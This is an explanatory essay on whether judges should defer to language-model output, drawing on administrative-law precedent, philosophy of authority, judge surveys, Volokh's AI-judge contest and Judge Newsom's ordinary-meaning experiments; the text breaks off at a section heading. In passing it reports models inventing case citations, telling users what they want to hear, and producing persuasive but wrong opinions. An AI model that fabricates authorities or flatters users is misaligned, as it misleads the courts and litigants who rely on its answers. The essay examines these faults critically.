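# Should Legal Systems Defer to AI Decisions Because the Systems Seem to Understand the World?

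## What it means for a court to defer to an AI system

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Judges and lawyers now use them to find precedents, summarise filings and draft orders. Because the output often reads as if its author understood both the law and the dispute, some judges and lawyers have proposed giving it weight in legal decisions, or even letting it settle them. Others would refuse to defer to such a system no matter how accurate it became.

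Much of the appeal of deferring to an AI system comes from a short argument that people seldom state. It starts from the system's apparent understanding, meaning that the system produces the kind of output a person who understood the matter would produce, by whatever process.

1. The system writes what someone who understood the law and the facts would write.
2. So the system understands the law and the facts.
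3. Whoever understands a question better should be believed about it, so the judge should believe the system.
4. So the system's decision should stand in law.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has defended a similar argument. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes his test for an AI judge, under which a program should in principle be accepted as a judge if its opinions persuade readers well enough to keep beating those of human judges in writing contests. This version goes directly from step 1 to step 4 and makes no claim about understanding. The longer version is more useful here because it separates three inferences, any of which can fail while the others hold.

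The move from 1 to 2 can fail because something other than understanding may have produced the text. A student, for example, can memorise a model answer and reproduce it in the exam, but be lost once the examiner changes the facts. Sometimes checking the sources is enough to dispel the appearance of understanding. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US judges, quotes one judge whose law clerk had written a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. The tool's version cited eleven cases, ten of them fake. This is a single anecdote about a product the judge could not name, but it shows that a text can look like a legal memo and still be unreliable.

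Even if the system does understand, step 3 also requires that it understand the question better than the judge does and that its text report that understanding honestly. A good trial lawyer may know the case better than anyone else in the room, but the judge still doesn't take her closing speech on trust, because her job is to win. Language models have a related fault, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One judge whom Jaitley and colleagues surveyed complained about this.

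It can also be reasonable to believe a system's output when the system doesn't understand the subject. A breathalyser has no understanding of alcohol, but courts credit its readings because people have tested the device. A defender of step 3 could therefore replace step 2 with a record of the system's accuracy. That would be a better argument, though it would no longer rest on how the output reads.

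The last step, from 3 to 4, fails because knowing the right answer does not give a person or a machine legal authority. A retired appeal judge in the public gallery may know the right answer to a point of law that the trial judge is getting wrong, but her opinion has no legal force. The mistaken ruling binds the parties until a higher court reverses it.

### Believing a source and being bound by it

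Lawyers have long distinguished epistemic deference from legal deference. Epistemic deference is believing something because it comes from a source better placed to know. In its strongest form, which philosophers call preemption, the source's conclusion replaces one's own reasons on the question. Legal deference is treating another body's conclusion as binding, or as presumptively right, in a legal decision.

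An expert witness gets epistemic deference at most. When an engineer testifies about why a bridge fell, the judge or jury may have little choice but to take her word on the physics. But the other side can cross-examine her and call its own engineer, and no rule requires the court to accept her testimony.

Appeal courts owe trial judges legal deference on the facts. In US federal courts, an appeal court must leave a trial judge's finding of fact alone unless it is clearly erroneous, even if the appeal judges would have found otherwise. Part of the reason is that the trial judge watched the witnesses and so is better placed to know the facts. But the same rule covers findings that rest on documents alone, which the appeal judges can read just as well. The rest of the reason is division of labour, since the legal system gives trial courts the job of settling the facts. Appeal courts decide questions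 of law afresh.

The closest parallel to an AI adviser is probably the expert government agency. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court considered seven employees of a Fort Worth packing plant who wanted overtime pay for the several nights a week they spent in or near the company's fire hall in case an alarm went off. The federal official who administered the wage law had published his views on such cases, and he thought the waiting time should count as work, except for the hours spent sleeping and eating. No statute specified how much weight courts should give his opinion. The justices held that it did not bind them, but that it came from "more specialized experience and broader investigations" than a judge was likely to have. Its weight, which lawyers now call *Skidmore* weight, would depend on the thoroughness evident in it, the validity of its reasoning, its consistency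 with earlier and later pronouncements, and whatever else gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

Forty years later, in *Chevron* (1984), the same court went much further. Under the Chevron doctrine, a judge first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If it had, the judge followed Congress's answer. If the statute did not address the question or was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if she would have read the statute differently. This deference on questions of law lasted until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing businesses challenged a rule of the National Marine Fisheries Service. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs court review of agencies, requires judges to exercise independent judgment about what a law means.

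The government had argued that because agencies know their subjects, Congress must have wanted them to resolve the ambiguities. The majority accepted the premise, at least on technical matters, but rejected the conclusion. It said an agency's interpretation may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but it "cannot bind a court". Although the case concerned herring fishing, this is the gap between steps 3 and 4 of the argument.

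The parallel is limited because *Loper Bright* interprets a statute about agencies and does not mention AI. The ruling leaves Congress free to give an agency discretion, within constitutional limits, and the statute still requires courts to review agencies' findings of fact deferentially. A legislature can therefore create legal deference, but on the majority's reasoning, an adviser cannot acquire it simply by being well informed. An AI system would also lack one of the credentials that counted in *Skidmore*, where the official had formed his views "in pursuance of official duty".

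### How a language model produces text

A developer starts with a very large collection of text, usually including statutes and judgments, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. If the text so far is x₁ … xₜ₋₁ and the next token is xₜ, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection. After "the defendant moved to", a trained model will give "dismiss" a much higher probability than "Portugal".

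That produces a model that continues documents well but is not yet an assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. They also train recent models on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, where the model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Training on ratings is risky because an answer that pleases the rater scores well even if it is wrong.

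To answer a question, the software runs the model on the text of the question, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It usually picks partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen, a graduate student in economics and law, described more than 800,000 queries to the commercial models of the time about the meaning of legal texts. The answers changed over the months, and adding an irrelevant remark such as "Red is the best color in the world" could also change them.

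Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether a case exists, and a made-up citation in the right format is a probable string of tokens. Klapper, in *How Large Language Models Work*, an outline for administrative law judges, attributes such inventions to developers optimising systems for fluency and not for accuracy. (This is apparently Shlomo Klapper, whose company sells an AI tool to courts.) Legal research products try to prevent this by searching a database first and giving the model the documents they find. That makes invented cases rarer, but, as Jaitley and colleagues point out, it does less to stop a model from citing a real case and misstating its holding.

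Step 2 could still be true even though a language model is trained only to predict the next token. Knowing what training rewards leaves open what the model has to work out internally to predict well. Predicting the last page of a judgment from the first twenty might well require something like following the argument.

### What the rule of law asks for

Even an AI system that understood the world would have to meet the standards of the court that used it. One of these is the rule of law, the ideal that those in power act under public, general and stable rules, which accountable officials apply after a fair hearing.

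In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller set out eight requirements: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably constant over time, and officials should follow them. Joseph Raz started from the idea that law must be able to guide people's conduct. He arrived at a similar list and added institutions to support it, including independent, accessible courts that hear both sides. Jeremy Waldron puts more stress on procedure. He argues that anyone the state is about to coerce should be able to appear before an impartial tribunal, present evidence, argue about what the law means, and get reasons that respond to the argument.

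Kolt applies the requirements of Fuller and Raz to AI systems far more capable than people. Such systems could make law unstable by changing rules faster than anyone can learn them. They could also reason in ways people cannot follow, or require precautions no human could take. Rules that adapted in real time would be neither general nor public. Kolt also allows that AI might instead strengthen the rule of law by making law more consistent.

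Smaller versions of these worries about a future legal order already arise. If a court relied on a commercial model and the vendor updated it in March, two litigants with the same case might get different answers in February and April, though no legislature had changed the law. A judge who adopts a passage she could not have defended herself also has trouble giving the losing party the reasons Waldron has in mind.

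The ideal of the rule of law can also count in favor of AI. Fuller's last requirement, that officials apply the rules as announced, is largely a demand for accuracy. A system that applied the rules more faithfully than judges do would help meet that requirement, though accuracy alone would not give anyone a hearing.

### How much a judge hands over

How much judgment a court gives up to an AI system depends on the task it assigns. When the system does research, it finds authorities or answers questions about the law, and the judge reads the sources and reasons from them. When it drafts, it writes up a decision the judge has already made. When it recommends, it proposes an outcome before the judge has settled on one. When it decides, its output takes effect without anyone judging the matter afresh.

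Even a judge who uses an AI tool only for research defers to it somewhat, because the judge can't weigh a precedent that the tool failed to find. Some judges would allow little more than research. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who has consulted ChatGPT about the everyday meaning of a word, told the Harvard panel that judges should not ask it the question that the case presents.

An AI system can produce the same document whether it is drafting a ruling or recommending one. The only difference is whether the judge decides before or after the AI writes it. For *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu interviewed three judges who draft with AI, and all three insisted that they make up their minds first. One of them, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has AI build a chronology of the case before a hearing and sometimes has it draft the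 ruling in areas of law he knows well.

The best available figures come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues, which Rodriguez also co-authored. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges they had identified, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, just over 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% never had. Westlaw's AI research product was the most popular, ahead of ChatGPT.

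The breakdown by task matters more for deference. Of the 110 judges who answered that part, 30.0% used AI for legal research, but only 1.8% used it to draft documents that they file in cases, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% (two judges) to "make decisions". The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", so these answers are weak evidence that two federal judges have let a chatbot decide a case.

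All these figures are uncertain. More than three quarters of the sampled judges did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually hostile to it. Only six appeals judges answered. Fifteen respondents who reported using some AI tool also ticked "I don't use AI in my work", which suggests that the 60% includes a lot of very light use. Judges may not know what their clerks do, and the survey left out state judges, who are the majority in the United States. The title of Northwestern University's announcement of the results, *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026), is true of the replies if "adoption" can include having tried a tool once.

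State courts are testing a product that does more than research. Learned Hand, a start-up named after the American judge, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it calls an AI clerk. The Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract for it in 2025, after a pilot. According to Learned Hand (2025), users in the pilot compared the tool's work with the court's own work in past cases. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states also use it.

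CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* describes two more pilots, both from 2026. Seven staff attorneys in Riverside County have access to the tool under a $10,000 agreement and mainly use it to draft research memos. Los Angeles County has a contract for roughly $314,000. Six judges there and their research attorneys use the tool to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions a California judge can issue before hearing argument.

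A tentative ruling of this kind is a recommendation if the judge has not yet reached a view when the draft arrives, whatever the court calls it. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worried that such drafts could subtly sway a judge. His concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Klapper, the company's founder, calls the tool a "judicial sous chef" and says that no technology company should make consequential decisions for the public.

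The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided. The contract also allows its use in live cases and covers criminal motions to exclude evidence or reopen a conviction. Learned Hand says that it tests for accuracy and bias, but the company had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

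## The case for deferring to AI decisions

The case for deferring to an AI system builds on Joseph Raz's theory of authority. Raz argued that someone has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. For example, a ship's captain who wants to keep off the rocks has good reason to follow a harbour pilot, because the pilot's directions serve that purpose better than the captain's guesses would.

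Raz added that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it rests on. In his example, two people take their dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on each side and decides. If the parties then weigh that decision alongside the same reasons, they count those reasons twice and might as well not have gone to an arbitrator.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if a person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the question out alone, the authority's belief should preempt, or replace, their own reasons.

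Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, states the argument for AI systems, although he himself would treat their output as one reason among others. It rests on a track record. If a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its verdicts, and mixing in your own judgment risks making you less accurate. Lange thinks this is especially tempting with AI because some narrow systems don't tire, improve faster than a human expert can, and have no career to protect. (The last point is weaker for a commercial product, since its vendor has plenty to protect.)

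### The arithmetic of a track record

Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and an AI system 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Over many cases their answers combine like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 72% | 8% |
| Judge wrong | 18% | 2% |

The judge and the system disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. A judge who always follows the system is right 90% of the time. If she instead overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she is right 85% of the time, made up of the 72% of cases where both are right, 9% from disagreements where she follows the system, and 4% from disagreements where she overrides it.

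Splitting the difference therefore gives her only half of what the system could have added. Overriding the system helps only if she can pick out its mistakes. More than half of her overrides have to be right, but she is right in only 31% of their disagreements. Feeling sure of her answer isn't enough, because she presumably felt sure in many of the cases she got wrong.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A judge and a model that learned from the same precedents may well go wrong on the same hard cases. Suppose they are both wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%, while each is as accurate overall as before. They then disagree in only 14 of every 100 cases, and the system is right in 12 of those 14, or 86%. So correlated errors strengthen the argument for following the system when the two disagree. Always following it still gives 90% accuracy overall, and overriding it in a random half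 of the disagreements still gives 85%. But agreement is less reassuring, because an answer they share is right only 91% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors are independent.

The case for deferring is much weaker if the system's 90% accuracy comes from other kinds of case. A judge who is right 80% of the time would drop to 70% by following a system that is only 70% accurate on the kind of case in front of her. An average can hide this. A system that is right in 95% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones is right in 90% overall when four in five cases are routine. If the judge is right 80% of the time on both kinds, she should follow the system on routine cases and trust herself on the rest, which would make her right 92% of the time. But she would have to recognise which cases are unusual.

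All of these figures also depend on someone being able to check the answers. A biopsy can settle whether a radiologist read a scan correctly, but no comparable test can settle whether a contract term was unreasonable, so a defender of AI judges has to find another way to measure their performance. Lange thinks few current systems have the record his argument requires, and the ones he considers closest include narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

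### Judging the opinion by whether it persuades

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) is a thought experiment about a program that can write a legal argument as well as a lawyer. Volokh tries to evaluate the program without a set of correct answers, using a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program competes against, say, ten average human performers on ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which competitor is the machine. It passes if it does at least as well as the average human competitor, since the best people were never available for every post. A program being considered for the Supreme Court would instead compete against respected appeals judges.

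For an AI judge, the task is writing judicial opinions. The panel might consist of retired judges, who score each competitor by how often its opinions persuade them. Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness as the measure because lawyers disagree about what is correct, fair or wise, and the same lawyer will often find several answers defensible. The panel must agree with the result, not just admire the craft. He argues that panelists who repeatedly agree with an author's results can't sensibly call that author bad at judging. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it would be hard to justify preferring "judges who are proven to produce a worse work product".

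Volokh thinks anyone who can build a program that writes winning briefs can build an AI judge with little extra work. The AI judge would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and issue the one it estimated to be most persuasive. Courts would start by having it draft opinions for judges to review. Once the judges found they almost never had to change the drafts, they could let it decide cases. A law firm does something similar when it stops checking an associate's briefs and makes her a partner.

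He doesn't think winning the contest would give the program legal authority. In the United States, he says, most AI judgeships would need special constitutional authorization. He also considers hacking a serious practical obstacle.

### Claude on the Supreme Court's cases

Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer at Jenner & Block who argues before the U.S. Supreme Court. He gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in all 37 cases that the court had decided on the merits so far that term and asked it to decide them. Claude reached the same result as the court in 27 of them (73%). In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the court's, and in one of those, *DeVillier v. Texas*, the court had sent the case back without deciding the question. He concluded that Claude was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now".

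The match rate is less impressive than it sounds. In *Justice Alito*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Josh Blackman recalls a machine learning algorithm that he and his colleagues built to predict the court's decisions. At its peak, around 2016, it was right about 70% of the time, using data that people had coded for each case. The comparison is rough, because the two programs worked on different court terms and Unikowsky asked Claude to decide the cases, not to predict the outcomes. Claude's 73% also comes from only 37 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 85%, so the matches alone can't distinguish legal reasoning from a decent forecast.

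Unikowsky was impressed mostly by the written analysis. The evidence for its quality is the opinion of one lawyer who knew Claude had written it, whereas Volokh's contest requires a blind panel and human competitors.

Justice Elena Kagan has also praised Claude's legal analysis, and her praise is harder to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Kagan Says She Was Impressed by AI Bot Claude’s Legal Analysis* reports that she told a judicial conference Claude had done an exceptional job on one of Unikowsky's questions, about the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Kagan had written both majority and dissenting opinions on the clause. But she knew she was reading Claude's work, and analysing opinions the court has already published is closer to a law clerk's job than to deciding a new case.

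In 2025 Unikowsky moved on to oral argument. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and key precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a civil rights case he had argued and won, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. "Many of its answers were as good or better than mine," he told Law360 (*Top Supreme Court Atty Touts AI Version Of Own Argument*, 2025). Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, also found the result striking, but note that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question.

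In Above the Law's *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now. Honestly, That Tracks*, Joe Patrice objects to the polish of AI advocacy. He points out that when a lawyer hesitates over a hypothetical, the judge may learn where the argument is weak. A system that answers everything smoothly removes that signal. This also matters for AI judges if, as Volokh proposes, the same technology will both argue and decide the case.

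Unikowsky's proposal is more modest than his praise for Claude. He told Law360 that handing the Supreme Court over to AI was "a bit of a tough ask", but he supports using AI in arbitration, in the very slow appeals over veterans' benefits, and perhaps for the arguments of people who represent themselves.

The justices have evidently heard of Unikowsky's experiments. On 30 March 2026 he was arguing *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*. The case asked whether a federal court that had paused a lawsuit for arbitration could later confirm the arbitrator's award. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, Justice Samuel Alito asked him, "do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?" After the laughter, Unikowsky said no, and that he adhered to the wise judgment of the court. An advocate could hardly have said anything else mid-argument, so the reply is poor evidence of what he thinks.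 Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* (2026) reports that the court ruled unanimously against his client in May.

### Consistency, delay and cost

Other arguments for deference start from the flaws of existing courts. Two people with the same claim can get different results because they drew different judges. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, says repeatedly in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that people are unreliable. Volokh explains that a judge may favor a friend's client or a lawyer who gave money to her election campaign, or may feel sorry for one side.

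Programs, too, can pick up prejudices from the cases they learn from. Volokh replies that a program is easier to test than a judge. An examiner can give it a case with a white defendant, wipe its memory, and give it the same case with a black defendant, which is impossible with a judge.

This argument doesn't automatically apply to today's language models, because their answers can change by chance, after a software update or in response to an irrelevant remark. A court could prevent much of this variation by fixing the model's settings and using a single version, but the system would then repeat the same mistakes. If it misread a filing deadline, it would harm people in every court that used it, rather than only those on one judge's docket, until someone noticed the error and corrected it everywhere at once.

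The argument from delay is simpler. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) writes that AI can read the papers on a motion and draft a ruling quickly and competently, and he expects overburdened courts to find this irresistible. Volokh stresses cost, since many people can't afford a good lawyer, or any lawyer. Without AI decisions, they may never bring a claim, or may get a ruling too late to help, as when a tenant wins after she has had to move out.

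Delay and cost are good reasons to use AI somewhere in the process, but they support deference only if human review is the bottleneck. If the judge still reads the whole file and reasons through the case herself, AI saves her the typing and some research. The large savings come when she stops doing that, and then the system's accuracy matters a great deal.

### A record in place of understanding

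Critics object that nobody can see why a language model gave a particular answer. Volokh accepts that an AI judge's written reasons might not match the process that produced the result, but he says the same is true of people. Judges often can't tell with confidence why they believed one witness over another, because they react first and then compose an explanation. Frazier, introducing Courtney Cox's article *Hardwiring Hercules?* for Lawfare, reports that Cox also thinks humans often struggle to explain their decisions, especially when a judge is unsure what she ought to do.

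This reply answers people who reject AI judges only because they are opaque, but it gives no reason to trust AI judges. If neither a human judge's explanation nor a program's reliably describes how the decision was made, an observer has to evaluate both by their results.

Volokh imagines two AI judges. Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, which hardly resembles following a rule. Volokh would still appoint Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often than Hal's, because he judges whether an AI follows rules by the opinions it produces.

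Philosophers disagree about whether a system like Robby could be an epistemic authority. According to Lange, Alvin Goldman holds that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments, while Rico Hauswald holds that it only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange leans towards Hauswald's view, because some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. Someone who shares Goldman's view could answer that these systems are instruments, like the breathalyser, but a judge can believe a well-tested instrument without deciding whether it is an authority.

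The best case for deference rests on the system's performance and doesn't require it to understand anything. But people trust an experienced judge with a new kind of dispute partly because they assume she understands the law and can apply it there. Someone who defends deference on performance alone can't assume this about an AI system, and has to test it again whenever the kinds of cases change.

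### Whether a persuasive opinion is a correct one

The performance argument also depends on a sound measure of performance, and Volokh's version uses persuasion. A panel's agreement is evidence that an opinion is right only to the extent that right opinions persuade the panel more often than wrong ones. Suppose that some legal questions have right answers and that a program's drafts reach them 80% of the time. If the panel accepts 90% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 78% of all drafts, and 92% of those are correct.

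Now suppose the developers improve only the program's writing, and the panel then accepts 95% of the correct drafts and 80% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises to 92%, but the program is no better at law than before, and only 83% of the accepted drafts are correct. Volokh's design makes this more likely because it picks whichever outcome the program can defend most persuasively.

He answers that retired judges have spent decades listening to people whose job was to persuade them, and should be good at spotting manipulation. That experience probably helps with appeals to emotion, but it helps less with a confident misstatement of a real precedent, unless the judges look it up. A contest that gave them the full briefs, the best opinion for the other side and time to check the sources would measure something closer to correctness.

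Even a careful panel can apply only the standards it already has. In 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to one in *Plessy v. Ferguson* to uphold racial segregation on trains, and a panel of judges from that period would probably have found the majority opinion persuasive. Volokh could fairly reply that courts choose human judges in much the same way, by asking people they trust who seems to have good judgment. His contest can show that today's judges consider a program as good as they are. That is useful to someone deciding whether to replace judges with the program, but it is weaker evidence than the 90% accuracy in the track-record argument.

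Volokh himself would test fact-finding by accuracy rather than persuasion. He would give the program and several experienced judges mock cases with recorded testimony, in which the organisers already know what happened, and count how often each finds the truth. Parts of legal analysis can also be tested for accuracy, since anyone can check whether a cited case exists, whether it held what the opinion claims, and whether a deadline had passed. A panel's agreement could then be the test for the remaining judgment calls.

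Arbitration is probably the best place to try deferring to AI decisions. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases, and on the acceptable results, before either accepts an AI arbitrator. They could then judge the arbitrator by a standard they both accept. Consent also helps with legal authority, because parties can agree to be bound by an arbitrator whom no government appointed. The American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* describes an AI arbitrator the association built for construction disputes between two parties. It works only from documents, and a human arbitrator remains involved.

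## The case for treating AI output as evidence that a judge weighs

A judge can take an AI system's answer seriously without letting it replace her own reasoning. On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one reason she weighs with all her others. Several philosophers hold this view about human experts, and Lange extends it to AI. He thinks three familiar objections to preemption, in which the verdict replaces her own reasoning, are stronger when the authority is a machine.

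One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. A layperson sometimes knows a fact that the expert missed. Lange worries that when an AI system is usually right, its users will assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. For example, a judge who saw a witness turn pale at a question might assume that a model's output reflected that reaction, even though the model was given only the transcript.

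Another objection to preemption is that it can entrench misplaced trust. People in a closed community may trust its leaders so completely that they can't tell when the leaders are wrong, and under preemption they should go on trusting them. Lange thinks AI systems make this trust harder to escape because they shape what users see and show no hesitation or self-doubt when they fail. The last point is overstated for language models, which often hedge, though not necessarily when they are wrong.

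The remaining objection is that people who defer to AI lose their own grounds for what they believe. Lange imagines a doctor who sets aside her own medical reasoning for an AI diagnosis that comes without reasons, and so holds a belief she can't explain. A judge who uses a language model is better off than the doctor, because the model at least gives written reasons that the judge can check against the law and the record.

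### When to withhold deference

Lange turns these worries into a rule. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

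Otherwise, the user defers.

That last line seems to undo much of the original claim. Lange defines the view as adding the system's output to the user's own reasons, but when none of the four conditions applies, the user does exactly what preemption would require. A defender of preemption could also accept most of the conditions. A harbour pilot has no special authority on the open sea, or after he has run three ships aground, or when an equally good pilot disagrees. These facts bear on whether he is an authority on the question at all. Only the condition about evidence the system lacked lets the user's own reasons on the question count against the verdict.

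Still, that condition requires the judge to keep her own reasons in mind after she sees the system's answer, so that she can tell whether it missed one. Lange hopes this will stop experts from losing their skills. He also thinks it supports human control on grounds of accuracy, without a moral premise.

In a courtroom, the conditions for withholding deference would apply constantly, because the judge has often seen and heard things the model was never given, and few legal tools have a validated domain. Under Lange's rule, a judge today would therefore seldom reach the default of deferring to the system. That default would start to matter only once some system had built up a record on a well-defined kind of case.

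### What selective overriding is worth

In the earlier example, where the judge is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, they disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The system is right in 18 of these and the judge in 8. Suppose the judge can tell, imperfectly, when the system is wrong, so that in these disagreements she overrides 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. Compared with always following the system, she gains 4.8 correct decisions and loses 1.8, which makes her right 93% of the time instead of 90%.

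More generally, let c be the share of the system's errors that she overrides and r the share of its correct answers that she overrides, both counted within the disagreements. Her accuracy in percent is then

90 + 8c − 18r.

Overriding helps only if 8c is greater than 18r, so the judge must catch errors at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she rejects correct answers.

The same figure determines how strong her own reasons must be to override the system. If both answers to a yes-or-no question start out equally likely, the output of a system that is right 90% of the time favours its answer by 9 to 1. Her own judgment, at its usual 80% accuracy, favours the opposite answer by 4 to 1. Together they favour the system's answer by 9 to 4, so a judge who weighs both will still side with the system in an ordinary disagreement. She should override it only when her reasons in this particular case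 would justify more than 90% confidence on their own. A signed receipt that the system never saw might do that, but her general impression that the tenant was lying probably wouldn't.

This explains why the total evidence view and preemption so often lead to the same advice, and why a judge has less room to override a system as it improves. If a system is right 99% of the time, the judge would have to catch its errors at about 25 times the rate at which she rejected its correct answers.

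Correlated errors have a similar effect. If she and the system are both wrong in 8 of every 100 cases, the system is right in 12 of their 14 disagreements and the threshold rises to 6. The judge who overrides 60% of errors and 10% of correct answers then gains 1.2 cases and loses 1.2, so she does no better than if she had always followed the system.

### Judge Newsom's two experiments

American courts already use advice that doesn't bind them. Under *Skidmore*, they give an agency's opinion as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Kevin Newsom has proposed a similar role for AI in finding the ordinary meaning of a legal text, which is what its words would convey to a competent ordinary reader.

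He first did so in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, a 2024 case before his court, the Eleventh Circuit, which is a federal appeals court. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. A lawsuit over a child's injury followed, and Snell's insurer refused to cover it. The dispute depended on whether the work was "landscaping", a word the policy didn't define. The trial judge consulted several dictionaries and decided the work wasn't landscaping.

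Newsom spent hours on the same question. The dictionaries left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve plants or be decorative. He had once regraded his own yard without improving its looks, and he had considered that landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why, and he didn't trust his intuition.

So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The reply defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with examples including paths, fences and water features. Then they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it could be, while Google's Bard was more equivocal.

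None of this affected the result. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. Newsom joined the opinion and described his experiment in a separate concurrence.

There he suggested that language models might supply data points alongside dictionaries and the usual canons of interpretation. His main argument was that the models learn from a vast amount of everyday writing, from dissertations to comment threads, and so can predict how people ordinarily use a word. They also take account of context and cost little to consult, whereas surveying the public would be impractical for most courts. He also had doubts about corpus linguistics, in which researchers count how words are used in large collections of text, because the people who assemble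 the collections have so much discretion.

Newsom conceded that language models have several weaknesses, including that they invent facts and underrepresent people who write little online. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only a sled. In the American South the word can also mean a knitted cap, which could matter to a court in Atlanta. He also decided in hindsight that he should have asked only the general question about the meaning of "landscaping", and not the one about trampolines. He was "not—not, not, not—suggesting" that a judge should apply a model's definition mechanically to the facts.

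That September the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*, in which a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he tried ChatGPT again. Its answer, which Techdirt reproduces, defined the phrase in terms of physical force or a device such as handcuffs. Because he agreed with this answer, he asked Claude as well.

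Because a model's answers vary slightly between runs, he put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that he found a "common core" in the thirty answers. He thought the small differences resembled those a pollster would find among people. Law360's *Concurring 11th Circuit Judge* (2024) quotes his conclusion that the models may have "a valuable auxiliary role as we aim to triangulate ordinary meaning".

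Triangulation works best with independent sources, and three models trained on much of the same text are not very independent. That text presumably includes dictionaries, so when the models' answers match the result a judge gets from dictionaries, as they did in *Deleon*, the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Asking the question thirty times usefully shows that an answer is stable, but all thirty answers could share the same mistake.

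Judges' readings of "physically restrained" have varied far more than the models' answers did. In her concurrence, Judge Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun and four that don't. All three judges in *Deleon* thought the robber had not physically restrained the cashier, but they upheld the longer sentence because their court's earlier decisions bound them to.

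### Testing predictions against signed contracts

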